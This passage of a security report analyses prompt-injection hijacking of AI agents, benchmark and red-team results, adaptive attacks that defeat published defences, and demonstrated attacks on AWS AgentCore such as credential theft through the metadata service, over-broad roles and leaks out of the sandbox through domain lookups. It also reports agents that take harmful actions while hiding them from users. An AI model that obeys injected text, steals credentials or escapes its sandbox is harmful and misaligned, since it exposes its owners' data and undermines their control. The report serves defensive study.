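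NCSC gave more detailed advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that NCSC recommended sandboxes for higher-risk agents, network connections that are closed by default, and a way to halt an agent immediately. NCSC also warned organisations not to rely solely on safeguards in the model or the agent framework. Its definition of the blast radius is useful for an agent with several providers, because it includes API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys (which give remote access to machines) and signed-in sessions. A company that lists all of these will know what to revoke after an attack.

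None of this guidance binds a company by itself. The joint document makes recommendations, and NCSC describes its August advice as interim until formal guidance replaces it. NSA's sheet comes closest to an official specification, because NSA issues specifications for national security systems, the US Department of War and its contractors. But the sheet also only makes recommendations, and it sets no deadlines or penalties. The joint guidance cites no NIST standard written specifically for agents. It uses NIST's general standards, including its "zero trust" architecture, in which a system verifies each request instead of trusting it because of where it comes from.

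### One attack path under four classifications

Suppose a hostile ticket leads the support agent to query the data warehouse and email the result to the attacker. The table classifies this attack using the four works' descriptions of their categories, though another analyst could reasonably classify it differently in some cases.

| Step | Sotiropoulos and colleagues (OWASP) | Kim and colleagues | Dehghantanha | ASD's ACSC and partners |
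|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the ticket and follows its instructions | Agent goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection; wrong instruction following | Malicious content provider, entering through the prompt | Behaviour risk |
| It queries the warehouse under its own identity | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse | Unconstrained data flow | Unauthorised access through a cloud service | Privilege risk, as a confused deputy |
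| It emails the result | Tool misuse | Unconstrained data flow; private data leakage | Data exfiltration | Behaviour or accountability risk |

All four describe the first step, in which a stranger's text gains influence over the agent, but they fit the query less well. OWASP's summary of privilege abuse mentions leaked credentials, but here the agent uses valid access that it holds for its normal work. Kim and colleagues define unauthorised actions as ones that change something, and a query only reads. Dehghantanha says attacks through cloud services usually depend on over-broad tokens, but this path could work even with a carefully limited token, because the agent needs the warehouse to answer genuine tickets. The agencies' confused deputy fits best because it concerns whose request the agent is carrying out.

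None of the ten headings in OWASP's list refers to leaked data, and OWASP places EchoLeak, a data theft, under goal hijack. A company that wants to know how its data could get out has to look through several entries. The two academic reviews treat leakage as a separate category.

The categories overlap, as Goel's six classes do, so counts depend on how each company classifies an attack. One company might record the path as a single goal hijack, while another might also record tool misuse and privilege abuse. Their totals would then differ even if they had suffered identical attacks. Published sources already classify the attack through GitHub's MCP server differently. OWASP lists it under supply chain vulnerabilities, and Kim and colleagues cite it as prompt injection. NSA attributes what appears to be the same case to permissions that covered both private and public repositories. Each description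 identifies a different failed trust decision and suggests a different repair.

The path also crosses providers twice, from AWS to Google Cloud and then to the mail service. None of the four classifications has a category specific to these crossings. Kim and colleagues' "unconstrained data flow" includes them, but would also include a transfer between two files on one machine. Dehghantanha's entry for cloud services mentions lateral movement, in which an attacker uses one compromised system to reach others, but doesn't distinguish movement within a cloud from movement between clouds.

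In their joint guidance, the agencies warn that OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS may miss attacks unique to agents. They still recommend OWASP and ATLAS for threat modelling, and their further reading includes OWASP's newer list for agents.

NSA comes closest to describing how data crosses from one service to another. It notes that MCP servers with no direct connection may still receive information that their shared client passes on freely. It describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a client that also used a trusted WhatsApp server. The client followed the malicious server's tool description and exposed WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. The description had been harmless at installation and changed only after the server's second use, so the user's original approval no longer applied to what the tool did.

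A security team can make such a crossing visible by noting, for each step of a catalogued path, which provider issued the credential and which provider's log records its use. For the hostile ticket, this would show that Google Cloud logs the query and the mail provider logs the email.

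## Laboratory tests of agent hijacking

Researchers use hijacking benchmarks to estimate how often a model would follow instructions in a hostile ticket. They give an agent an ordinary job, plant an attacker's instruction in the material it will read, and record what it does.

In a benchmark, a support agent might be given the user task of finding out why a customer's data export failed and replying by email. The tester hides another instruction in the customer's support ticket, telling the agent to send a different customer's record to an outside address. The services are simulated, with invented customers in the database and a mail tool that records messages without sending them. After the run, a script checks whether the agent gave the customer the right answer and whether it emailed the record to the outside address. Over many runs, these checks give a task completion rate and an attack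 success rate. Testers need both rates because an agent that refuses every request is safe from hijacking but useless. An agent may also answer the customer and leak the record in the same run, in which case its owner has little reason to look at the logs because the task appears to have gone well.

Even this simple scoring can mislead. *CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity language model, includes a replay of attacks from a public competition. In a scenario about a fake FedEx approval, the model made the forbidden call even when neutral text replaced the attacker's, and the checker still counted a success.

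### How new attacks changed an old score

InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both from 2024, were early benchmarks for indirect injection. InjecAgent sorts attacks by type of harm. AgentDojo, built by researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack account and a bank, and pairs user tasks with malicious ones in each. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that both cover only agents that call tools, leaving out coding agents and agents that operate a screen. The benchmarks also don't check whether an attack hides itself from the user, and they aren't updated regularly.

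The lack of updates matters most, as the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) found in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the institute's tests on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best performers on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model, using some of the workspace tasks and holding back the rest for testing. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on those remaining tasks.

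The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target. CAISI added more malicious tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and the agent often carried them out.

Attacks succeeded 57% of the time across five such tasks, but this average hides large differences between them. Getting the agent to run a malicious script often worked, while an elaborate theft of files followed by a ransom demand rarely did. The support agent's owner would care far more about some of these attacks than others. Trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate to 80%.

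AgentDojo is still useful for comparing defences, but its original attacks no longer reveal much about new models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the commonly used robustness tests as saturated, meaning the latest models score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Developers now rely more on new attacks, written either in public competitions or with programs that adapt to the model.

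### Defences inside the model, and the attacks that beat them

Low attack success rates can be misleading for defences as well as for models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one's design. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

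The automated attacks run in a loop. A program proposes hostile texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best ones to write the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrites the promising texts. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model itself improves with each round. The study also included a competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

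Ten of the defences target prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers tell the model which text to trust | Search | Above 95% (as low as 1% with old attacks) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The harness repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% (as low as 1% with old attacks) |
| StruQ | The developer trains the model on examples of injection | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
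| MetaSecAlign | The developer trains the model on examples of injection | Search | 96% (2% with old attacks) |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags hostile text | Search, with the classifier's score as feedback | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier flags hostile text | Search, with the classifier's score as feedback | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A model must repeat a secret key despite the incoming text | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
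| MELON | The agent runs again without the user's request, and the harness compares the tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The other two defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material from the model. Attacks using reinforcement learning beat RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100% of the time.

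Prompt Sandwiching, which reminds the model of the user's task, failed against an attack that presented the malicious action as a step the task required. Models trained on injections still followed text that imitated messages from the system's owner. The classifiers missed injections that read like routine office notes. A support agent receives hundreds of such notes, and a classifier strict enough to stop the hostile ones would also block messages from genuine customers.

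Nasr and colleagues let their search program see each classifier's confidence score and gave it plenty of computing power, advantages that a stranger submitting a support ticket would lack. But human attackers with only limited feedback still found 123 successful injections against the classifiers in the strictest setting. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is the best of the ten, because the results for the ten come from different benchmarks.

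Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful because they stop unsophisticated attacks with little overhead. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* says that no detector catches every injection, so Google also sets fixed rules outside the model that limit which addresses its agent may contact.

Adversarial training, in which a developer trains the model on attacks, may also do better than StruQ and MetaSecAlign did. In earlier research on image recognition, it worked when developers kept searching for new attacks during training and failed when they used a fixed collection. OpenAI takes the more promising approach with GPT-Red, an attacking model that it trains through self-play and uses to find weaknesses before release. Using a larger fixed collection does not replace the search for new attacks. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz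 (2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, has run the largest public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early one, in which participants competed for money by trying to make agents break their rules. In one example, the attacker talks directly to a medical assistant and gets it to disclose another patient's records. The competition's successor, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, is closer to the support agent's problem because participants can only plant text in something the agent reads. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held rounds in late 2025, early 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026.

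Dziemian and colleagues analysed the first competition in this series. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user no hint of it in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.82%) than against those that operated a screen (3.13%) or wrote code (2.51%).

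Every model failed at least once. Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that more capable models were not always safer.

The most worrying result is that some attacks work on several models. The organisers tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack against a strong model and then use it on a company without knowing which model the company runs.

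Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for a single turn, since participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much. But the rates average everyone's attempts, including beginners', and a skilled attacker who reuses the best texts would do better. On Qwen3 VL, for example, the selected attacks worked 53% of the time. The rates also leave out harmful actions when the attack wasn't hidden, although these can still cause harm, such as the loss of a company's customer data. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of cases, nearly twice its official rate.

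### Scores from 2026

Developers publish their test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports a test with 1,130 attacks from a later round of the arena, selected because they worked on many models. A single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases. For the older Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the related model Luna.

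These numbers come from a company comparing its product with competitors' products. They also rest on a fixed set of attacks, and CAISI's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how quickly a new attack can change such a score. Anthropic therefore also tested against attackers who adapt. The table gives results for models that reason in text before they act. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios where at least one attempt worked.

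| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 is much harder to hijack than its predecessor in all three settings. The coding result may overstate its resistance, because the attacking program was refined against earlier models rather than Opus 5. The zero for browsing comes from a mode in which one filter inspects what the agent reads and another blocks dangerous actions. This result does not rule out occasional failures. If the mode failed in 2% of all such situations, a random sample of 129 would still contain no failures about 7% of the time.

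Reasoning first doesn't reliably protect a model from hijacking. In coding tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in browsing tests the rate was higher with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, gives results for newer models from Gray Swan's own comparison. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that picks its model by price could get one with a very low or a very high failure rate.

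Other figures are harder to use. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a score from OpenAI that implies a failure rate just under 3%, but nobody can compare it with the other figures without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. The security firm PromptArmor advertises its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's figure of 2.5% for the same model contradicts this claim.

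### What repeated attempts add

The number of attempts matters because trying again costs an attacker almost nothing. Anyone can send the support agent a hundred tickets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At a busy help desk, a model this resistant would probably still fail within a day or two against a determined attacker.

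But attempts on the same agent are rarely independent, and published results show how inaccurate the formula can be. The first two rows below use figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the other rows use figures from Anthropic.

| Test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
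| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, writing code | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a screen | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success in every row, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the last row, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in one scenario and never in another, for an average of 1%. After a hundred attempts in each, the attacker has an 87% chance of having succeeded at least once in the first scenario and no chance in the second. The average is 43%, but the formula gives 63%.

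This is only partly good news for the owner of a support agent, who can't tell from the published average whether the agent resembles the weak scenario. If it does, repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success even faster than the average suggests.

Earlier attempts can also help later ones, because an attacker who sees how the agent responds can improve the next ticket. His hundredth attempt may be much better than his first. But a hundred strange tickets might attract attention, and Anthropic notes that real attackers face this risk, unlike those in its tests. An attacker can avoid it by sending one ticket to each of a hundred companies. Those attempts are probably closer to independent, though companies that use the same model share its weaknesses.

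### Goel's experiment

All these tests measure whether an attack can hijack a model. Goel's 80-run experiment also measured what happens when the owner removes some of the agent's authority. His agent used GPT-5.1 and had tools to read files, write files, run shell commands, send web requests and start a build pipeline. He ran each of four scenarios ten times without protection and ten times with a simple safeguard.

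He counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for instance by using a privileged tool it didn't need, opening a secret or sending data out.

| Scenario | Safeguard | Unsafe runs, before and after | Task completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the shell when reading and writing files would do | A list of permitted tools | 40% → 0% | 70% → 60% |
| Instructions in a repository file redirect the agent | A content filter | 90% → 50% | 100% → 100% |
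| Commands read secrets from the agent's environment | Removal of the secrets from the environment | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| A pipeline script sends secrets out | A policy check on the script | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

Secrets leaked in every unsafe run except those in the first scenario, where "unsafe" means only that the agent chose a more powerful tool than it needed.

With only ten runs per group, a zero in the table doesn't mean that the danger is gone. A safeguard that still failed 26% of the time would produce ten clean runs in a row about once in 20 tries. With the content filter, unsafe runs dropped only from nine to five. If the filter did nothing and the 14 unsafe runs were split randomly between the two groups, a gap at least this large in the filter's favour would appear about 7% of the time. The two drops from 100% to zero are far too large for chance to explain.

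Those two safeguards still have an advantage that doesn't depend on the sample. An agent can't leak a secret that isn't in its environment, whatever a hostile file tells it to do, and a pipeline can't send out secrets if the check stops the script. The content filter has to recognise hostile text, which the adaptive attackers learned to disguise. It was also by far the slowest safeguard, adding 3,218.6 seconds because the agent kept retrying around the filtered text. The policy check saved 207.9 seconds because the agent spent less time exploring.

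Goel tested one model in four invented scenarios and says the rates apply only to his setup. Real agents often need the access that his safeguards removed.

### What simulated services leave out

AWS checks the real support agent's role on each request, but a simulated database has no such role unless the tester adds one. In AgentDojo the tools are simulated, and in the arena that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the tools' replies were either prepared in advance or written by another language model. A successful attack in these tests means that the model asked for a harmful action. Whether a cloud provider would have carried it out is a separate question, and the chance of real harm is roughly

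P(harm) = P(the model obeys) × P(the permissions allow it) × P(nobody stops it)

where each factor assumes that the previous steps have happened. Benchmarks estimate the first factor, and a simulated tool that accepts every call sets the second to one.

The simulation exaggerates the danger for a company with tight permissions, where the agent's role might not be able to read the table the attacker wants, or an employee might have to approve the email. If permissions are loose, the simulation can miss the worst outcomes, because it may contain no metadata service from which a script could fetch credentials and no build pipeline with access to production systems. The arena also allowed only one turn and one planted text, so its results don't cover cases where a false note stays in memory for weeks or one agent passes hostile text to another.

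The gap between simulated tests and real deployments is widest for attacks that cross providers. A tester would need a working AWS role, the trust arrangement with Google Cloud and an OAuth grant for the mail to follow a hostile ticket from the customer database to the data warehouse and out through the mailbox. Any of these could block the attack or let it through, and a tester can't find out which by using a simulated mailbox.

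Some tests are getting closer to business software. The arena attacks that *CT0* replays include six meant to make an agent create an unauthorised administrator in Salesforce, a customer-records system, and six meant to make it leak company email through MCP. Against Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, two of the Salesforce attacks produced the forbidden call, and none of the email attacks did. The test checked only for the call, not whether a real Salesforce account would have let the agent create an administrator.

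The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Gray Swan has since organised a three-week contest against production agent harnesses, in which attackers have to get past the harness as well as the model. Beam's developer is one of the contest's sponsors.

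## Demonstrated attacks on the cloud providers' agent platforms

Researchers who attack the cloud providers' own products can test whether a real cloud carries out a hijacked agent's requests, because their test agents run under real roles on real virtual machines. A successful demonstration shows that an attack path worked on a particular version with particular settings, but not how often it would work again or whether criminals use it.

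Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the platform's settings. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attacks on a sample AWS workshop application in *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*. In the application, a supervisor agent hands work to three others that advise on energy use. Acting as ordinary chatbot users, the researchers got the agents to describe their instructions and tools, and then to file a fraudulent refund ticket. They had switched off the prompt-attack filter in Bedrock, AWS's service for building with AI models. Once they switched it on, it stopped all the attacks, and they found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. But they had developed the attacks with the filter off, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such filters can do much worse against attacks that adapt to them.

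Results can also vary between runs of the same attack. The security vendor AuthMind hid instructions in a file for an agent that monitored a storage bucket. On some runs the agent followed them completely, and on others it recognised them as unusual and declined. A write-up that described only a successful run would not have shown this variation.

Many of those who find these weaknesses also sell protection against them. Zenity announced a security product for AgentCore in December 2025, the same month its researchers reported a serious weakness in AgentCore to AWS. They later published the work under a title claiming that one prompt had "Collapsed The Entire Cloud Security Model", as listed in Zenity Labs' *Security Research*. Because alarm helps such companies sell their products, AWS's bulletins and fixes are useful confirmation of their findings. Customers also have a reason to want outside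 testing. Madelein van der Hout, the Forrester analyst, told Observer that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent runtime and the security controls, customers still need ways to test whether the controls work.

### Agent God Mode

AWS offers a starter toolkit, a command-line program that sets up an agent on AgentCore. It creates the environment where the agent runs, a memory store, a repository for the agent's container image (a package with its code and settings) and an execution role. In April 2026, Unit 42 reported that this role gave the agent access to far more than the resources created for it, and called the problem "Agent God Mode".

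The role allowed an agent to download any container image in the company's AWS account, including those of unrelated applications, and to call any other agent. The agent could also run code in any of the account's code interpreters, which are sandboxes with their own execution roles, so an agent with few permissions might use those of a more privileged interpreter. The role also let the agent read and write the memory of every agent in the account.

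An attacker still needed the memory's identifier, a partly random name, to open another agent's memory. Unit 42 used one agent's role to download a second agent's image and found the identifier in a settings file inside. *AgentCore or AgentSore*, from Mitigant, another security vendor, describes reproducing this attack and then exposing the second agent's conversation history with a single request. Each step looked like legitimate activity, which makes the theft hard to detect.

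AWS replied that the toolkit's roles do not follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing. Customers could always write a narrower role, but the toolkit assigned the wide one automatically, and people who use a toolkit to avoid writing permissions are the least likely to replace it. Unit 42 does not say how many companies used these roles in production.

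A shared role of this kind changes the odds for every agent in the account. Suppose a company has 20 agents, each with an independent 5% chance that someone hijacks it within a year. With separate roles, an attacker who wants the payroll agent's memory has to hijack the payroll agent, so the chance is 5%. With God Mode roles, any of the 20 will do, and the chance rises to

P = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The payroll agent may never read a word from outside the company, but a public chatbot in the same account makes it reachable.

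### AgentCorruption, link by link

Unit 42's attack path starts with an attacker who already controls an agent. Zenity Labs demonstrated how an outsider could gain that control, and presented the attack, called AgentCorruption, at a conference in Toronto on 8 October 2026. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) describes the attack chain.

The attack begins with a message to a public agent, such as a customer-support chatbot, that has a tool for sending web requests. The message tells the agent to send a request to the metadata service, the internal address that supplies credentials for the agent's role. The model sends the request, and neither the harness nor the network restricts the tool to outside addresses. This is direct prompt injection, but it requires very little from the model because the tool is meant for looking things up at an address.

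The metadata service then returned temporary credentials because AgentCore still accepted an older form of request that needs no session token. The service therefore treated a request from the agent's web tool like one from the agent's own software. The agent passed the credentials back to the attacker, who could use them from outside the machine.

The credentials gave whatever access the role allowed, and AgentCore's default role again covered much more than one agent. The researchers could list and call the other AgentCore agents in the same account and region (a geographic area of AWS's cloud), download their images and read their source code. They could also read conversations, and Zenity Labs adds that they could delete conversations or hijack them by tampering with the chat history. The access Zenity demonstrated stayed within a single customer's account, although Spcnet.it's headline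 refers to all the agents in a region, which sounds as though one customer could have attacked another.

The researchers also wrote instructions into an agent's long-term memory that made it forward future conversations to an address they controlled. Revoking the stolen role would not have stopped the forwarding, because the instructions would have remained in the agent's memory.

| Date | Event |
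|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the toolkit's roles to AWS |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports AgentCorruption to AWS |
| 28 January 2026 | AWS sends Unit 42 clarifications about its findings |
| By February 2026 | AgentCore's metadata service requires session tokens |
| By September 2026 | AWS addresses the excessive permissions |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes |

The dates of the two repairs come from SC Media, which drew on reporting by The Register. AWS took about nine months from Zenity's report to fix the permissions, even though Unit 42 had by then made a similar complaint about the toolkit. According to Spcnet.it, the default role can no longer call other agents, read their private conversations or open stored secrets indiscriminately. Companies that copied the old permissions into their own roles should still check them, because the new default doesn't change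 customers' policies. AWS has since announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026).

Spcnet.it reports no known criminal use of AgentCorruption, but attackers do try similar requests elsewhere. In October and November 2026, Amazon's decoy servers recorded a campaign in which attackers' own AI agents stole keys from exposed AI applications. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* says the records included attempts to reach cloud metadata services by making a vulnerable application send the request. Amazon could not verify every recorded outcome, and the applications named were not AgentCore agents.

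### What a session token does not protect

The February repair works because a caller must now get a session token first, which takes a different kind of request from the one that fetches a web page. A simple page-fetching tool can't make that request, but code running inside the virtual machine can, and the agent's own software must make it to use its role.

In 2026, researchers at BeyondTrust, which sells tools for managing privileged accounts, obtained role credentials from four parts of AWS's AgentCore: the runtime that hosts agents, the ready-made harness, the code interpreter and a browser that agents can operate. In each case they got the credentials from a metadata service that required a token. For the runtime and the harness, they needed only one permission, which lets its holder run commands on the agent's machine with full administrative rights.

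The attacker starts with an AWS identity, such as a developer's stolen login, and uses it to obtain the agent's role, which may have much broader permissions. The model never receives the request, so its resistance to prompt injection doesn't matter. Only agents that callers sign in to with AWS credentials are exposed, because agents that require a separate identity token reject the command. AWS recommends giving permission to run commands directly only to people who need it, but its ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes that permission.

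The attack is also easy to miss in the logs. By default, CloudTrail records the creation of an agent or interpreter, but not the calls that BeyondTrust used to extract credentials. A customer has to turn on additional logging to see who made those calls. AWS automatically sets up a command log for the runtime and the harness, but the customer has to configure one for the code interpreter. AWS cannot see what happens inside a browser session.

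Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* instead checks prompts, flagging those that mention the metadata service or AWS keys. It might well have caught the opening message of AgentCorruption. It would not catch BeyondTrust's commands, which never pass through a prompt. It might also miss hostile text in a document that the agent opens later, since it checks what the caller supplied.

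### Flaws in the code interpreter and the toolkit

An outsider may not need a stolen login to run code in an interpreter. In September 2026, BeyondTrust published two vulnerabilities in the software kit for building AgentCore agents. The kit includes a helper that installs Python packages in the interpreter. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the helper put the package's name into a command and relied on a list of forbidden characters to block dangerous input. The list was incomplete, so an attacker could add commands by writing them into the name.

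This is the same kind of mistake as SQL injection, and unlike prompt injection, it has a conventional fix. AWS fixed the first flaw (CVE-2026-12530) in version 1.6.1 by replacing the list with a stricter check of the name. BeyondTrust then found that part of Python's naming format still let commands through (CVE-2026-16796), and AWS fixed that in version 1.18.1. AWS scored both flaws 7.3 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 8.4 on a newer one.

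An attacker could steal credentials this way only if the developer used a vulnerable version of the kit, text that the attacker could influence reached the helper, and the interpreter had an execution role. Such text could come from a user, from content the agent was processing, or from the list of required packages in a stranger's code repository. In the last case, the agent could trigger the attack just by installing every package on the list, without disobeying its owner.

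The virtual machine's isolation held, so the commands stayed inside the sandbox, but an attacker could still use stolen credentials outside it. BeyondTrust recommends not assigning the role when the code doesn't need AWS, and AWS tells developers never to give the helper a package name that a model produced.

Code in the interpreter's sandbox mode could still look up internet domain names. AWS had advertised this mode as "complete isolation with no external network access", according to *Cracks in the Bedrock*, zabuqasem's summary of Unit 42's work. A lookup goes to a server chosen by the domain's owner, and both the query and the answer can carry hidden data. Code in the sandbox could therefore send information out and receive instructions.

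BeyondTrust disclosed the same gap on 16 March 2026. PointGuard AI's *Bedrock Agents Escaped the Sandbox and Shared Each Other’s Memories* reports that AWS scored it 7.5 out of 10 but declined to fix it permanently. AWS instead updated the documentation and recommended that customers who need real isolation run the interpreter in a private network they control. An attacker has to get code into the sandbox before using the gap. Hackread's *Researchers Find Data Leak Risk in AWS Bedrock AI Code Interpreter* mentions two ways this could happen, through tampered packages and through code written by the AI itself.

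A sandbox that can leak even small amounts of text is a serious problem if it holds credentials. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* points out that some of the sandbox role's permissions were useless inside the sandbox because code there couldn't connect to the relevant AWS services. An attacker who copied the credentials out could use those permissions from elsewhere.

Besides its overly broad roles, the starter toolkit had a software flaw. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), versions before 0.1.13 did not verify who owned a storage location used when building an agent. An outsider might therefore have inserted code into the agent before it ran. AWS published the bulletin on the same day that BeyondTrust disclosed the name-lookup gap.

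### Google, and tool calls that no model made

In August 2026, two researchers described flaws at AWS, Google and the web-hosting company Vercel in which agent software ran tool calls without checking that a model had made them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in several of these attack paths the model never ran, so its training and filters could not stop the attack.

The most serious flaw at Google was in its Agent Development Kit, which developers use to build agents. The kit lets developers require a person to approve each call to a tool, but an attacker who could alter the agent's session history could forge that approval. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10, and Google fixed it in July by checking each approval against the tool and the values in the original call. Someone who can only submit a support ticket can't normally alter the session history, which limited who could exploit the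 flaw. It still matters because Meta's Rule of Two relies on human approval when an agent has all three risky properties, and that approval gives little protection if the software can't tell whether it came from a person.

AWS fixed its managed harness by the end of July, and customers did not need to do anything. A similar shortcut remained in Strands, the open-source agent software that the researchers say the harness is built on. AWS told the researchers that the behaviour is the customer's responsibility, and published a page telling developers never to build the message history from input that outsiders can influence.

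AWS also responded to the name-lookup gap with documentation, and its first public response to Agent God Mode was the same. This leaves customers to find the warnings and act on them. Google changed its software, but one case is too few to show that it handles such reports differently. The number of findings about AgentCore also doesn't prove that Google's or Microsoft's platforms are safer, since researchers may have examined AgentCore more closely.

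### Which link would have stopped each path

The table distinguishes three kinds of cause for the demonstrated attacks: hostile text that influences a model, ordinary software errors, and permissions or settings that allowed too much. A single attack path can combine them.

| Path | Injection | Software flaw | Permission or setting | Change that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent refund ticket on Bedrock | Yes | None found | Prompt filter off | Switching on the filter, at least against the attacks tested |
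| Agent God Mode | Not shown; the attacker already controls an agent | No | Default role covers the whole account | A role limited to the agent's own parts |
| AgentCorruption | Yes | No CVE reported | Metadata service without tokens; wide default role | Requiring tokens, for the theft of credentials; a narrower role, for access to other agents |
| Running commands on the agent's machine | No | No | Command permission granted too widely | Withdrawing the permission |
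| Package names | Possible but unnecessary | Yes | Role attached to the interpreter | A correct check of the name; leaving off the role would prevent credential theft |
| Name lookups from the sandbox | Possible but unnecessary | Network isolation weaker than advertised | Lookups allowed | Blocking outside lookups |
| Toolkit's storage location | No | Yes | No | Verifying the owner |
| Unchecked tool calls | No | Yes | Limited by the tools the agent has | Verifying that the model, or a person, authorised the call |

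A model that resisted every injection would have prevented only the refund ticket and AgentCorruption attacks as the researchers carried them out. Narrower roles would have helped in more of these cases. Attackers could still have gotten into the package helper or the agent's machine, but they could have done less with the stolen credentials. This agrees with the results of Goel's small experiment.

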